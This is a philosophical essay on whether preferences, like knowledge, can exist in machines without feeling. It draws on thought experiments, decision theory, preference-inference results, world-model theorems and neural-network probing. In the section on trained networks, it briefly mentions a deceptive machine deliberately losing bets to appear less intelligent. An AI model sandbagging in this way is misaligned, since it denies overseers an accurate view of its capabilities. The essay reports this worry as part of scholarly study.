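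Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish the difference between preference and belief that Eby's side needs, because Smithies and Weiss say the same about belief. They think Block's superblindsight patient has no reason to believe the information from his unconscious vision, just as radioman has no reason to turn on radios.

Someone who thinks that preference needs experience but knowledge doesn't could accept Smithies and Weiss's argument about desire and reject their argument about belief. A belief has to match the facts, and a mechanism can be reliable at matching them whether or not it feels anything. Basic desires have no fact to match, and Smithies and Weiss say that they are neither rational nor irrational. So something else has to make a desire a way of favouring an outcome, and feeling is a natural candidate. This is probably the best argument for treating preference and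 knowledge differently, though it assumes that nothing in a mechanism without feeling could make it favour an outcome.

Smithies and Weiss also accept a broader class of motivational states, found in both conscious and unconscious creatures. These states combine with information about the world to produce behaviour, and Smithies and Weiss deny only that all of them are desires. An ordering of outcomes that guides a machine's choices could belong to this class, so their theory leaves room for machines to have preferences in this weaker sense.

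### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes conscious beings that have goals but no feelings for or against anything. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. They see, think and act consciously but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan might spend its life advancing science because it judges science to be important.

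Chalmers thinks it is hard to deny that Vulcans have desires. They believe that certain goals are worth pursuing and do what they expect will achieve them. They also differ from radioman, who sees nothing to be said for turning on radios, whereas a Vulcan can explain why science matters. (Chalmers is inclined to say that even radioman wants to turn on radios, and has some reason to, if not a very good one.)

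Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns that people may not be imagining Vulcans correctly. He borrows the example of an injured motorcyclist so heavily anaesthetised that he has no bodily sensations, but is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan couldn't feel even this kind of pleasure. It would feel no attraction to science and no disappointment when an experiment failed. People who are sure that Vulcans want things may be thinking of Mr Spock, who has some feelings.

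This warning is useful, but a Vulcan imagined correctly still judges that science is important and acts on that judgement. Smithies discusses a similar case in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, in which a man does his duty without enjoying it or the thought of it. Smithies says the man may have no desire to do his duty and does it because he believes it is right. Smithies could say the same about the Vulcan and its science.

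That answer preserves a theory of desire, but it allows for preferences that involve no pleasure or enthusiasm. Mogensen distinguishes *behavioural* desire, which is simply being motivated to bring something about, from *attitudinal* desire, which involves finding the prospect pleasing or viewing it with enthusiasm. Mogensen's example is President George H. W. Bush, who said of a budget deal with his opponents, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". Bush had only a behavioural desire for the deal, but he clearly preferred it to no deal, in the sense that he ranked the two and chose accordingly. All of a Vulcan's preferences could be of this kind.

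Vulcans are also a problem for the idea that feeling determines how much someone wants something. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies holds that the strength of a desire corresponds to the pleasure a person is disposed to feel when imagining what they want. A scientist might have feelings a hundredth as strong as her colleague's but make the same sacrifices for the same research. On this theory, she wants the results only a hundredth as much. It seems more natural to say that she wants them just as much but feels less.

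If Vulcans are possible, and if ranking outcomes and choosing by that ranking is enough for preference, then preference doesn't require pleasure, pain or any other feeling for or against things. But Vulcans are conscious, so they don't refute the claim that only a subject of experience can have preferences. Chalmers uses them mainly to argue about moral status. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, but he is much less sure that it would be wrong to kill a zombie, even if zombies can have the same kind of desires as Vulcans.

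Vulcans are hypothetical, so they also don't show that anyone has ever had a preference without feeling. The closest real person Chalmers mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of positive feelings.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs responded to Vulcans by proposing that moral status depends on *motivating* consciousness, which includes any conscious state that gives its subject reasons for action. A conscious judgement that science is important would count, as would pleasure and pain. If the same idea is applied to preference, a preference would need to involve something conscious, but not necessarily a feeling for or against anything, so Vulcans would not be a counterexample.

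It is less clear what consciousness would then contribute. An unconscious copy of a Vulcan would rank the same outcomes, make the same sacrifices and give the same explanation of why science matters. Chalmers suggests that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being, but that restates the intuition about the thermostat without explaining it. Shepherd (2023), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, argues that people who drop the requirement for feeling because of Vulcans should feel pressure to drop the requirement for consciousness too, at least for well-being and moral status. The same pressure seems to apply to preference, since the Vulcan also lacks what the thermostat seemed to lack, which is minding what happens.

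### Rats that want what they don't like

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that the brain can separate being motivated to get something from enjoying it. He judges how much rats enjoy a taste by how they react. They lick their lips when they taste sugar, but wipe their mouths and shake their heads at tastes they dislike.

As Smithies reports, amphetamine raises the level of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and makes rats run faster towards sugary food. But the rats don't lick their lips more often when they eat it. Some rats will go after food that seems to disgust them. Rats with lowered dopamine show little interest in food and may starve unless somebody feeds them, yet they lick their lips as usual when they taste sugar. Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats reacted normally to tastes even after losing up to 99 per cent of the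 dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain.

Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he doesn't use the words in quite their ordinary sense. Chalmers takes the findings as evidence that motivation can exist without feeling. Smithies replies that the rats on amphetamine are in the same position as radioman. Being motivated to eat disgusting food gives them no reason to eat it, so on his view they don't want it.

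Smithies could also reply that his theory concerns the pleasure an animal takes in food it imagines, whereas the experiments measured reactions to food in its mouth. A rat might enjoy imagining the food and then dislike the taste. He thinks this is unlikely, and it would be very hard to test because nobody knows how to measure a rat's pleasure in something it is imagining.

The starving rat seems to prefer sugar judging by its face, but not by its choices. People usually assume that an animal's expressions and choices will agree, and when they don't, there may be no definite answer to whether it prefers something. The experiments do suggest that the states that produce effort and choice are physically distinct from those that produce signs of enjoyment, so an engineer might be able to build the first kind without the second.

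The rat experiments don't show that motivation can exist in something that feels nothing. A rat might lick its lips without enjoying anything, or enjoy something without licking them. A rat with almost no dopamine may still feel fear, pain and cold. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, Carruthers distinguishes feeling-based desires from states that merely set goals, but thinks that pleasure or displeasure plays a part in nearly all human decision making. Choosing without any feeling may seem stranger than it is because people hardly ever do it.

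### Faces that nobody noticed

In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger tested whether emotional reactions that people don't notice can change how much they want a drink. Participants judged whether faces with neutral expressions, each shown for 400 milliseconds, were male or female. Just before each one, a happy or an angry face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. Participants then rated their mood, poured themselves a fruit-flavoured drink and drank as much as they liked.

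Thirsty people poured and drank more after hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones. The faces had much less effect on people who weren't thirsty, and neither group reported a change in mood. In a second experiment, thirsty people shown happy faces were willing to pay more for the drink, and said they wanted more of it, than those shown angry faces.

The researchers concluded that emotional reactions can be unconscious and still change behaviour. But the participants were conscious throughout. They felt thirsty, saw the drink and tasted it, and were unaware only of what had altered their motivation. The experiments therefore suggest that a preference can change without the person noticing why or feeling any different overall, but they provide no example of a preference in something without experience.

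The participants' feelings may also have changed. Questions about mood could miss a slightly stronger attraction to the drink, and in the second experiment people reported wanting it more. Smithies and Weiss could treat those reports as evidence of the feeling their theory requires. The experiments were small, and psychologists have had difficulty repeating many results that depend on hidden images.

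### The sister on Mars

Even if only conscious beings can have preferences, those preferences might be about things outside them, which Eby denied. The commenter's choice between a sister living on Mars out of contact and a chatbot impersonating her after her death tested his claim well, because the decision depends on whether preferences can be about things outside the person who has them.

A powerful being called Omega offers the choice and then erases the chooser's memory of it, so guilt or pride about the choice can't affect the chooser's later experiences. Happy weekly chats with the chatbot then give the chooser better experiences than silence from Mars. Anyone who cared only about their future experiences should pick the chatbot, but the commenter picked Mars.

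Eby's reply therefore had to appeal to the pain of making the choice itself. On his account, the chooser can compare only their own reactions to two imagined futures, not two real futures. This plausibly describes how many people decide, but it doesn't follow that they are choosing between the reactions.

Suppose Omega also offers a pill that removes all the pain of the decision until the chooser has picked the chatbot. If the chooser wanted only to avoid that pain, this would be the best offer, with no distress now and happy chats later. Most people who picked Mars would presumably refuse the pill, because it does nothing for the sister. Eby could say that the thought of taking the pill is painful too. But that pain comes from caring whether the sister dies, so it can't show that the chooser cares only about pain. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a similar point in 1726 against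 the view that all action is selfish. He argued that people could not get pleasure from obtaining things unless they already wanted them.

Smithies distinguishes taking pleasure in *imagining* something from taking pleasure in the thing imagined. If a quirk of your brain made your toes tingle pleasantly whenever you imagined rain, that wouldn't make you want it to rain. A recovering alcoholic may take pleasure in the gin they imagine without being pleased that they are imagining it. The feeling happens inside the person, but it is directed at something else. In the same way, the chooser's distress is about the sister's death, not about the thought of it.

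A feeling can guide a choice without being what the choice is for. A navigator steers by a compass needle but wants to reach the harbour, and would be dismayed to find that somebody had put a magnet beside the compass to make the needle point the right way. We can find out what a preference is about by asking what would satisfy it. If Omega cheats and lets the sister die after the chooser has picked Mars, the chooser hasn't got what they chose, even though they felt all the relief of picking Mars and will never learn the truth.

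Eby's argument would also rule out knowledge of the world. People form beliefs through perceptions and memories, which are inside them just as feelings are. If choosing by a feeling made the preference about the feeling, then judging by a perception would make the knowledge about the perception. When someone in the thread asked Eby about this, he answered with his claim about knowledge of the actual territory. He can't keep that claim and also argue that whatever people evaluate through their own states must be about those states.

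Eby's best point was that the commenter hadn't thought to ask whether the sister would rather die than live cut off on Mars. He saw this as a sign that the chooser was managing their own feelings rather than looking after her. People do this sometimes. But not asking is a mistake only if the preference was supposed to be about what is good for her, since someone who wanted only relief would have no reason to ask.

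Eby accepted that asking would be better, but denied that it would make the preference about the territory. He said the chooser must first have had some experience of the sister and a reason to wish her well. That is true, but it explains how the preference began, not what it is about. Similarly, a sailor's knowledge is about the sea, even though the sailor needed some experience of the sea to acquire it.

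### The experience machine

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, gave a more famous example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you wouldn't know it wasn't real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. In a 2014 survey by Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of respondents said they would refuse.

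Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected they might be refusing for another reason, such as a preference for the life they already have. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake. They could stay, with no memory of having been told, or return to their real lives. He told some students that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. He told a third group only that their real lives were not at all like their simulated ones.

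| What the students learned about their real lives | Would stay in the machine | Would return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| nothing except that they were different | 46% | 54% |
| prisoner | 87% | 13% |
| multimillionaire artist | 50% | 50% |

If people valued contact with reality above almost everything else, far more than 13 per cent should have chosen the prison, and it is surprising that half turned down the life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many people who refuse to enter Nozick's machine are attached to the status quo and not to reality as such. Given his results, the usual refusal is not reliable proof that people care about more than experience.

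But they don't show that people care *only* about experience. Students who stayed may have wanted to keep their friends and projects, even after learning that these were simulated. And if pleasant experience were all that mattered, it is odd that 13 per cent would go to prison, though some may have misunderstood the question or doubted the story. The claim that preferences are only ever about experiences allows no exceptions, so if even one person who picked the living sister on Mars was choosing for her sake, it would be false no matter how many people in a survey stayed.

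### A label can be correct

Some good evidence supports Eby's claim that brains project preferences onto behaviour. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Although the shapes had no preferences, all but one student described them as living things, usually people, and many told a story in which one triangle bullied the others.

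However, a brain that applies a label too freely may still apply it correctly much of the time. People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, but they also see the real faces of other people. To show that nothing has preferences, Eby would have to show that the label "preference" never marks a real difference between things.

There does seem to be such a difference. The animators had fixed both paths in advance, so the triangle that appeared to chase the circle would have followed the same path if they had removed the circle. A dog chasing a hare turns when the hare turns, goes round a fence that blocks its way, and stops when it catches the hare. Anyone could check this without knowing what the chase feels like to the dog.

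## The view that preference is as mechanical as knowledge

A dog that turns when the hare turns differs from an animated triangle in a way that anyone can describe without mentioning feelings. Nesov thought "preference" named differences of this kind. When Eby pressed him for a definition that would cover both people and alarm systems, Nesov eventually defined a preference as an ordering of lotteries over possible worlds. An agent with a preference looks for the actions that, given what it knows, will bring the world as high in the ordering as possible.

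A possible world is a complete way things could go, and a lottery is a list of such worlds with a probability for each. An agent has to order lotteries because the results of its actions are rarely certain. Suppose a ferry company would rather arrive on time than late, and rather arrive late than sink. In fog, the ferry can wait and arrive late, or sail at once with a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 5 per cent chance of sinking. Ranking the three outcomes isn't enough to decide between waiting and sailing. Nesov's ideal was to give each outcome a utility and rank lotteries by their average utility. If arriving on time has a utility of 10, arriving late 9 and sinking −100, then sailing has an average utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and waiting has a utility of 9.

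A computer on the bridge could store these numbers, do the sum and keep the ferry in the harbour. Nesov's definition does not require the computer to fear sinking.

Nesov's own example was a burglar alarm with a camera, which recognises movement and calls the police. Its owner doesn't know who might break in, and doesn't decide whether to call the police when somebody does. According to Nesov, the owner has delegated some map-making and some decision-making to the alarm, which decides by itself, following the part of the owner's values that it implements. Another participant objected that the owner's map is still involved, since nobody would install an alarm that went off whenever a train passed. But the owner's map explains only why the alarm was installed. If the owner dies in the night, the alarm will still call the police about a burglar in the morning.

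Eby asked whether such an alarm has preferences or just produces outputs in response to inputs. The question is a good one for a simple alarm, because one response to one trigger is hardly an ordering of anything. A better alarm might estimate the chance that the movement is a burglar and not a cat, and compare a burglary that would cost £2,000 with a false call that would cost £100. It should then call whenever the chance of a burglar is above about 5 per cent. If the owner moves the silver to a bank, and a burglary would then cost only £300, the alarm should wait until the chance is above 25 per cent. This alarm responds differently to the same movement because the stakes have changed, which is much closer to what Nesov defined.

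### Two lists

The better alarm needs an estimate of what is happening, which is like a belief, and a figure for how much it matters, which is like a preference. Philosophers distinguish the two by their *direction of fit*. A belief should change to match the world, while acting on a preference is meant to change the world to match it.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man has bought margarine and the detective has written "butter", the detective should correct his record. If the man's shopping list has "butter" on it, the man should change what is in his basket.

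A thermostat contains something like both lists. When the room cools, its metal strip bends to match. The dial stays where it is, and the heating warms the room until its temperature matches the setting. The strip and the dial are both pieces of metal in certain positions, but they do different things.

The word "should" seems to bring back somebody who sets the standard. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith described the difference between belief and desire without using that word. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when its owner perceives that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to survive that perception and make its owner try to bring rain about. This works for most cases, but a stuck sensor no longer tends to follow the temperature, so by Smith's description it looks more like a second dial. To explain why it is a failed reading, we need to appeal to the sensor's function,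 which selection or design can provide.

Some states don't divide into knowledge and preference. Millikan has argued that simple animal signals can describe the world and direct action at once. A vervet's leopard call signals the presence of a leopard and also sends its hearers up a tree, and the monkeys may have no separate states for these two functions.

In the 2009 thread, one participant described utility much as Anscombe described her shopping list, and argued that if people cared only about their maps, they would want to sabotage their own map-making, since a flattering map is easier to get than a good life. Eby replied that people care about the part of their map that they have labelled "territory". But someone who cared only about that part could satisfy themselves by altering it, without changing anything in the world.

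Another participant ranked four situations from best to worst: correctly believing that a wife is faithful, discovering that she is cheating, being cheated on without ever suspecting it, and falsely believing that she is cheating. Eby objected that the distinction between the first and third is moot because a husband behaves exactly the same way in both. The participant answered that the distinction affects behaviour when someone is unsure. A person with this ranking who thinks there is an even chance of deceit will look for more evidence, whereas someone who wanted only to feel secure would avoid looking. A preference about the world therefore affects behaviour even though the person can reach the world only through a map, and a machine could have the same disposition to check.

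### Defining two states together

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used this pattern to define desire and belief in *Inquiry* (1984). Someone desires that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true. Someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true.

David Lewis had explained in 1972 why definitions that refer to each other, as these two do, need not be circular. In his example, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each did, including their dealings with one another. If only one trio of people fits the story, the audience can work out who X is without a separate definition of X. Lewis thought that everyday knowledge about the mind is a story of this sort, in which perception changes beliefs, and beliefs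 and desires together cause actions. On his account, a creature's beliefs and desires are whichever of its states fit the story, and those states could be electronic.

Eby would presumably have told Stalnaker and Lewis what he told Nesov, that such a definition is useful but leaves out the felt meaning of "preference". He may be right about the word, but knowledge has a felt side too, such as feeling sure of a friend's name, and Eby left this out when he said that knowledge could take mechanical form. Both knowledge and preference sometimes occur without the feeling. A nervous exam candidate may know a date but feel she is guessing, just as President Bush could choose a budget deal without any enthusiasm for it. If a definition by role is good enough for knowledge, Eby needs a reason to reject one for preference.

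### The price of a pound in the rain

Lewis's method assumes that only one set of beliefs and desires fits the story. Bets on the weather show how hard it can be to meet that assumption.

A cyclist thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. She would have to take a taxi home in the rain, so a pound is worth twice as much to her then. A bus passenger thinks that rain is twice as likely as dry weather, and a pound is worth the same to him in both. For a bet that pays *r* pounds in rain and *d* pounds in dry weather,

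the cyclist's value is ½ × 2*r* + ½ × *d* = *r* + ½*d*, and

the passenger's value is ⅔ × *r* + ⅓ × *d* = ⅔(*r* + ½*d*).

The passenger's value is always two thirds of the cyclist's, so they rank all such bets in the same order.

| Pays in rain | Pays if dry | Value to the cyclist | Value to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £22 | 11 | 7.33 |
| £7 | £7 | 10.5 | 7 |
| £10 | £0 | 10 | 6.67 |
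| £0 | £18 | 9 | 6 |

A bookmaker who offered the two people bets for years would never discover which of them expected more rain. Showing them both a barometer wouldn't help, because the reading would multiply each person's odds of rain by the same number.

Their choices would differ if they could change the weather. Suppose each holds the bet that pays £10 if it rains, and neither cares about the rain itself. The cyclist would give up to half her winnings to make rain certain by seeding the clouds, because this would double her chances of winning. The passenger would give up only a third. But even this test assumes that seeding the clouds doesn't change how much either of them values a pound.

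A 1954 theorem by the American statistician Leonard Savage seems to rule such cases out. It concerns choices between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if someone's choices obey certain axioms, they choose as if maximising average utility under exactly one set of probabilities. An observer could then infer the person's beliefs from their bets.

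Two of the axioms are supposed to ensure that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state. One requires that if a person prefers one prize to another in some state, she prefers it in every state she takes seriously. The other requires that if she would rather bet on one event than another, she would still do so if the prize were larger or smaller. The cyclist obeys both, because she always wants more money and would rather bet on rain whatever the stake. So Savage's conclusion that there is only one set of probabilities needs a further assumption, that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes this assumption as a convention that no pattern of choices could refute.

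The economist Robert Aumann described the problem to Savage in a 1971 letter. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she will probably live. One reply is to treat money with a living wife and money without her as different consequences. But Savage's framework also requires, for each consequence, an act that gives that consequence in every state. One such act would give the man a living wife even in the state in which she dies.

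Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows how general the difficulty is. Let *p* be someone's probabilities, *u* their utilities and *f*(*s*) what an act *f* gives them in state *s*. For any other probabilities *q*, none of them zero,

Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] *u*(*f*(*s*)).

An observer can replace *p* with *q* and compensate by multiplying the utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), so everyone who obeys Savage's axioms could have the same probabilities, however differently they behave. The observer can't even tell from people's choices what they think is impossible. Someone who ignores what a bet would pay if an asteroid hit the town may think that no asteroid will hit, or that money would be worthless afterwards.

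Baccelli also points out that, whichever probabilities the observer picks, the ranking of prizes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same in every state that affects the person's choices. Economists usually want no more than this from a measure of desire. In this limited sense, choices between bets identify desires fairly well but leave beliefs almost entirely open, which would have surprised Eby. Somebody who trusted only behaviour would have more reason to call the cyclist's beliefs a projection than to call her preferences one.

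### Losing at chess

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give their observer much more information than the bookmaker has. The observer knows how the environment works and exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more watching can't help. The observer has to divide this behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, which is any procedure that takes a goal and produces behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

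Without some limit on planners, any goal fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the goal it receives and always produce the observed behaviour. Suppose a woman plays chess with her daughter and usually loses. She may want to win but play badly, or she may be a good player who wants to lose. She may even want it to snow and have a planner that turns every goal into these chess moves.

The snow explanation seems needlessly complicated, so an obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair of planner and goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits also generates the behaviour, through the short extra step of applying the planner to the goal, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. They then describe three absurd pairs that are hardly more complicated than the behaviour:

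- The woman has no goal, and her planner simply produces her moves.
- Her only goal is to make, at each moment, the move that she does make, and she is perfect at achieving it.
- Her only goal is to avoid making those moves, and she is perfectly bad at achieving it.

All three pairs of planner and goal are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and how the planner treats goals leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs.

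The mistake could be serious for anyone trying to help, because a helper who gets the goal backwards will work hard to make the woman lose. If any goal is possible, then whatever the helper does, there is some goal for which the result falls short of the best by at least half the greatest possible shortfall.

They argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the right explanation could be the shortest.

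Eby's claim that mechanical systems "just have behavior" matches the first absurd pair, the planner with no goal. The result partly supports him, since a description without goals is always available and is about as simple as any other. But this description supports beliefs no more than goals, because it hides beliefs in the planner. If the woman just has behaviour, she has neither a belief about where her knight is nor a wish to protect it.

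People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Eby would call these assumptions the brain's inbuilt projection. But an inbuilt assumption can be a good one. For example, assuming that light usually comes from above helps people judge shapes. Stalnaker's definitions include a similar assumption, since they apply only to creatures that tend to do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, which rules out the perfectly bad planner.

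We can also examine a machine's parts as well as its behaviour. A traditional chess program has one component that scores positions and another that searches for moves leading to high scores. An engineer can reverse the scores without changing the search, and the program will then look for losing moves. The division between goal and planner is a fact about such a program's parts. Similarly, a betting computer might store its odds of rain in one place and the value of a pound in another, with only the odds connected to a barometer. We could then tell whether it resembled the cyclist or the passenger. A computer that stored only the rule *r* + ½*d* would resemble both equally, and there may be no further fact about which it was.

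### What a robot's choices reveal about a lever

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer who already knows an agent's goals can recover a model of the agent's environment from its behaviour alone, if the agent is good at achieving enough goals. They wrote partly in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent machines don't need internal models because the world is its own best model.

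Imagine a robot beside a faulty lever that works on 30 per cent of pulls. The robot also has a red button and a blue one. The observer picks a number *k* and gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press red first and then have the lever work at most *k* times in 20 pulls, or it can press blue first and then have the lever work more than *k* times. The robot can't affect how often the lever works, so its only real decision is which button to press.

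The chance of at most 5 successes in 20 pulls is about 42 per cent, and the chance of at most 6 is about 61 per cent. A robot that is good at this task will therefore press blue for every *k* up to 5 and red from 6 onwards. Without opening the robot or trying the lever, the observer can see it switch at 6 and estimate that the lever works on 6/20, or 30 per cent, of pulls.

The theorem applies this method to every transition between states of the environment. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the observer's estimate. Let *n* be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Then

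|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The robot's task has 41 subgoals: a button press, 20 pulls and 20 results. If *δ* is 0.1, the bound on the error for the lever is about 0.11. With 401 subgoals, the bound falls to about 0.03. Agents that only pursue immediate results need no model of this kind, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from such agents' behaviour.

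The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two possible actions and always chooses the same way in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

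*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and may be unable to see which state it is in, provided its chance of success is more than half the best possible. For agents that don't choose at random, the observer also needs only goals with two alternative sequences of subgoals, so the agent must be good at far fewer goals.

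All these results take the agent's goals as known. The observer gives the robot a goal and assumes that the robot is trying to achieve it. This assumption plays the same role as Savage's convention. Suppose the robot likes the red button, so that succeeding after pressing red is worth twice as much to it. It will press red whenever the chance of success that way is above one third, and switch at 5. The observer will wrongly estimate that the lever works on 25 per cent of pulls.

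Small mistakes of this kind matter less in longer tasks. With 2,000 pulls, the same liking for red would shift the estimate by less than half a percentage point. But if a robot doesn't care about the task and presses buttons at random, its presses reveal nothing about the lever, no matter how much it knows.

Richens and colleagues compare their method, which finds an agent's model from its behaviour and goal, with planning, which finds behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal from a model and behaviour. Even if the agent is perfectly rational, an observer needs to watch it in several environments to determine its goal fully, just as the observer needs to watch it pursue several goals to determine its model. Goals and models are in the same position here, since either can be recovered from behaviour with the help of the other. Armstrong and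 Mindermann's chess player shows that behaviour alone is not enough to determine the goal.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour contains the information needed to simulate its environment. They make no claim about whether the agent uses a model to plan, or about what it knows in any deeper sense.

### What use presupposes

On use-based accounts of knowledge, a map counts as knowledge because it helps some system succeed, and success requires some outcomes to count as better than others. If a mechanism knows where the channel is because it uses its chart to steer into harbour and not onto the rocks, then something in it must favour the harbour. A state that guides the mechanism to harbour across many winds and tides, and steers differently when the chart changes, has the role that Stalnaker assigned to desire. A mechanism with this kind of knowledge therefore already has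 something like a preference, so the claim that only knowledge can be mechanical is false.

Eby could reply that the standard of success might lie outside the mechanism. Kolchinsky and Wolpert score a bacterium by whether it survives, but the bacterium need not rank survival above anything. This reply is fair for very simple systems, which may have functions without preferences. It is less convincing for a machine that compares several routes and picks one, because the comparison itself ranks outcomes. Eby could also say, correctly, that nothing in this argument involves *feeling*, but he would then be conceding preference in Nesov's sense and disputing only the felt sense.

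A better reply is that knowledge doesn't depend on any particular preference, because it serves many different ones. A pilot who wants to save a ship and a wrecker who wants to sink it need the same chart. If the robot with the lever were trying to *fail* at every task, it would press red where a willing robot presses blue, but it would still switch at 6 because it would have the same information about the lever.

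Richens and colleagues' result supports this escape. Their method requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of simple goals, and the model it recovers is in principle enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. So it hardly matters there which goals the agent started with.

But how much an agent must know depends on what its goals are about. Cifuentes imagines a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that is good at goals about the real states must still have the right probabilities for moving between them, but one whose goals concern only what it observes can be perfect without knowing anything about the underlying world. This is a problem for Eby, who held that people know the territory but prefer only experiences. An agent that cared only about its experiences would often gain from knowing what causes them, but on an account based on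 use, it would know the territory only as far as that improved its experiences.

Somebody also has to decide which goals to count. In the discussion of Flint's essays, Chris Leong doubted that knowledge independent of goals would have a neat definition, because the importance of a fact varies so much with the goal. Flint accepted that knowledge is relative to a goal, but he still wanted to know why a description of the laws of physics gives its reader power over their surroundings when a random string of symbols gives none.

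If every conceivable goal counts equally, we can't explain the preference for the laws simply by saying that they serve more goals. Reciting a particular random string is a conceivable goal, and so is pointing to a particular grain of sand, so a list of the grains' positions would be as good as a chart.

The world seems to make some facts more widely useful than others, though. Suppose a harbour has 20 berths, all reached through one safe channel. The safe channel is equally likely to be the northern or the southern one, and each berth is equally likely to open to the left or the right. A captain who knows neither fact has a 1 in 4 chance of reaching a given berth at the first attempt. Knowing the safe channel raises this to 1 in 2 for all 20 berths. Knowing which way berth 7 opens raises it to 1 in 2 only for berth 7, so if captains are equally likely to want any berth, knowing the channel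 is 20 times as valuable on average. This ranking doesn't depend on any single captain's preferences, but it assumes that captains want to reach berths rather than individual pebbles on the beach.

So the escape separates knowledge from any *particular* preference. A chart with no preferences of its own can hold knowledge because it would serve many possible users with many possible aims. But those users must prefer some outcomes to others, or the chart would be no use to them. If machines can be such users, then machines can have the kind of preference that using a chart requires. If only people can, then a chart holds knowledge only because people could use it, which means there is a human in the loop.

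## What trained neural networks show

Kelvin gave his tide machine one wheel for each regular influence on the sea, but nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way. A neural network is a program with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers automatically until the program does well at some task, such as predicting the next item in a sequence. People choose the task and the examples, but they don't decide what the numbers should stand for. If training still produces a map inside the network, and the network uses it, then the same artefact contains both the map and its user.

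Flint had machines like this in mind. He might switch off his robot vacuum cleaner if he found that it had worked out human psychology, and not just stored videos of people, even if it had never acted on what it had learned. A commenter suggested testing a machine's knowledge by seeing what it would bet on, but Flint replied that a deceptive machine might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent. He hoped to read its knowledge from its internals instead, and accepted that this might be impossible.

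### How a probe works

While a network runs, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small model trained to predict one particular fact from that list. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the fact, train the probe on the resulting numbers, and then test it on new inputs. A *linear* probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. A stronger probe is itself a small neural network and can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

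If a probe succeeds, the network's state depends on the fact. But the traces of light on a computer's case also depend on facts about the room, and a strong enough probe might detect those too. A strong probe can even supply an answer that isn't in the network's state. John Hewitt and Percy Liang demonstrated this in 2019 with control tasks. Researchers often train probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Hewitt and Liang also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict that. Nothing in the network's training would have led it to represent these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. The stronger probes did almost as well on the random labels as on parts of speech. Linear probes did about as well as the stronger probes on parts of speech but much worse on the random labels, so their success on parts of speech is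 better evidence about the network.

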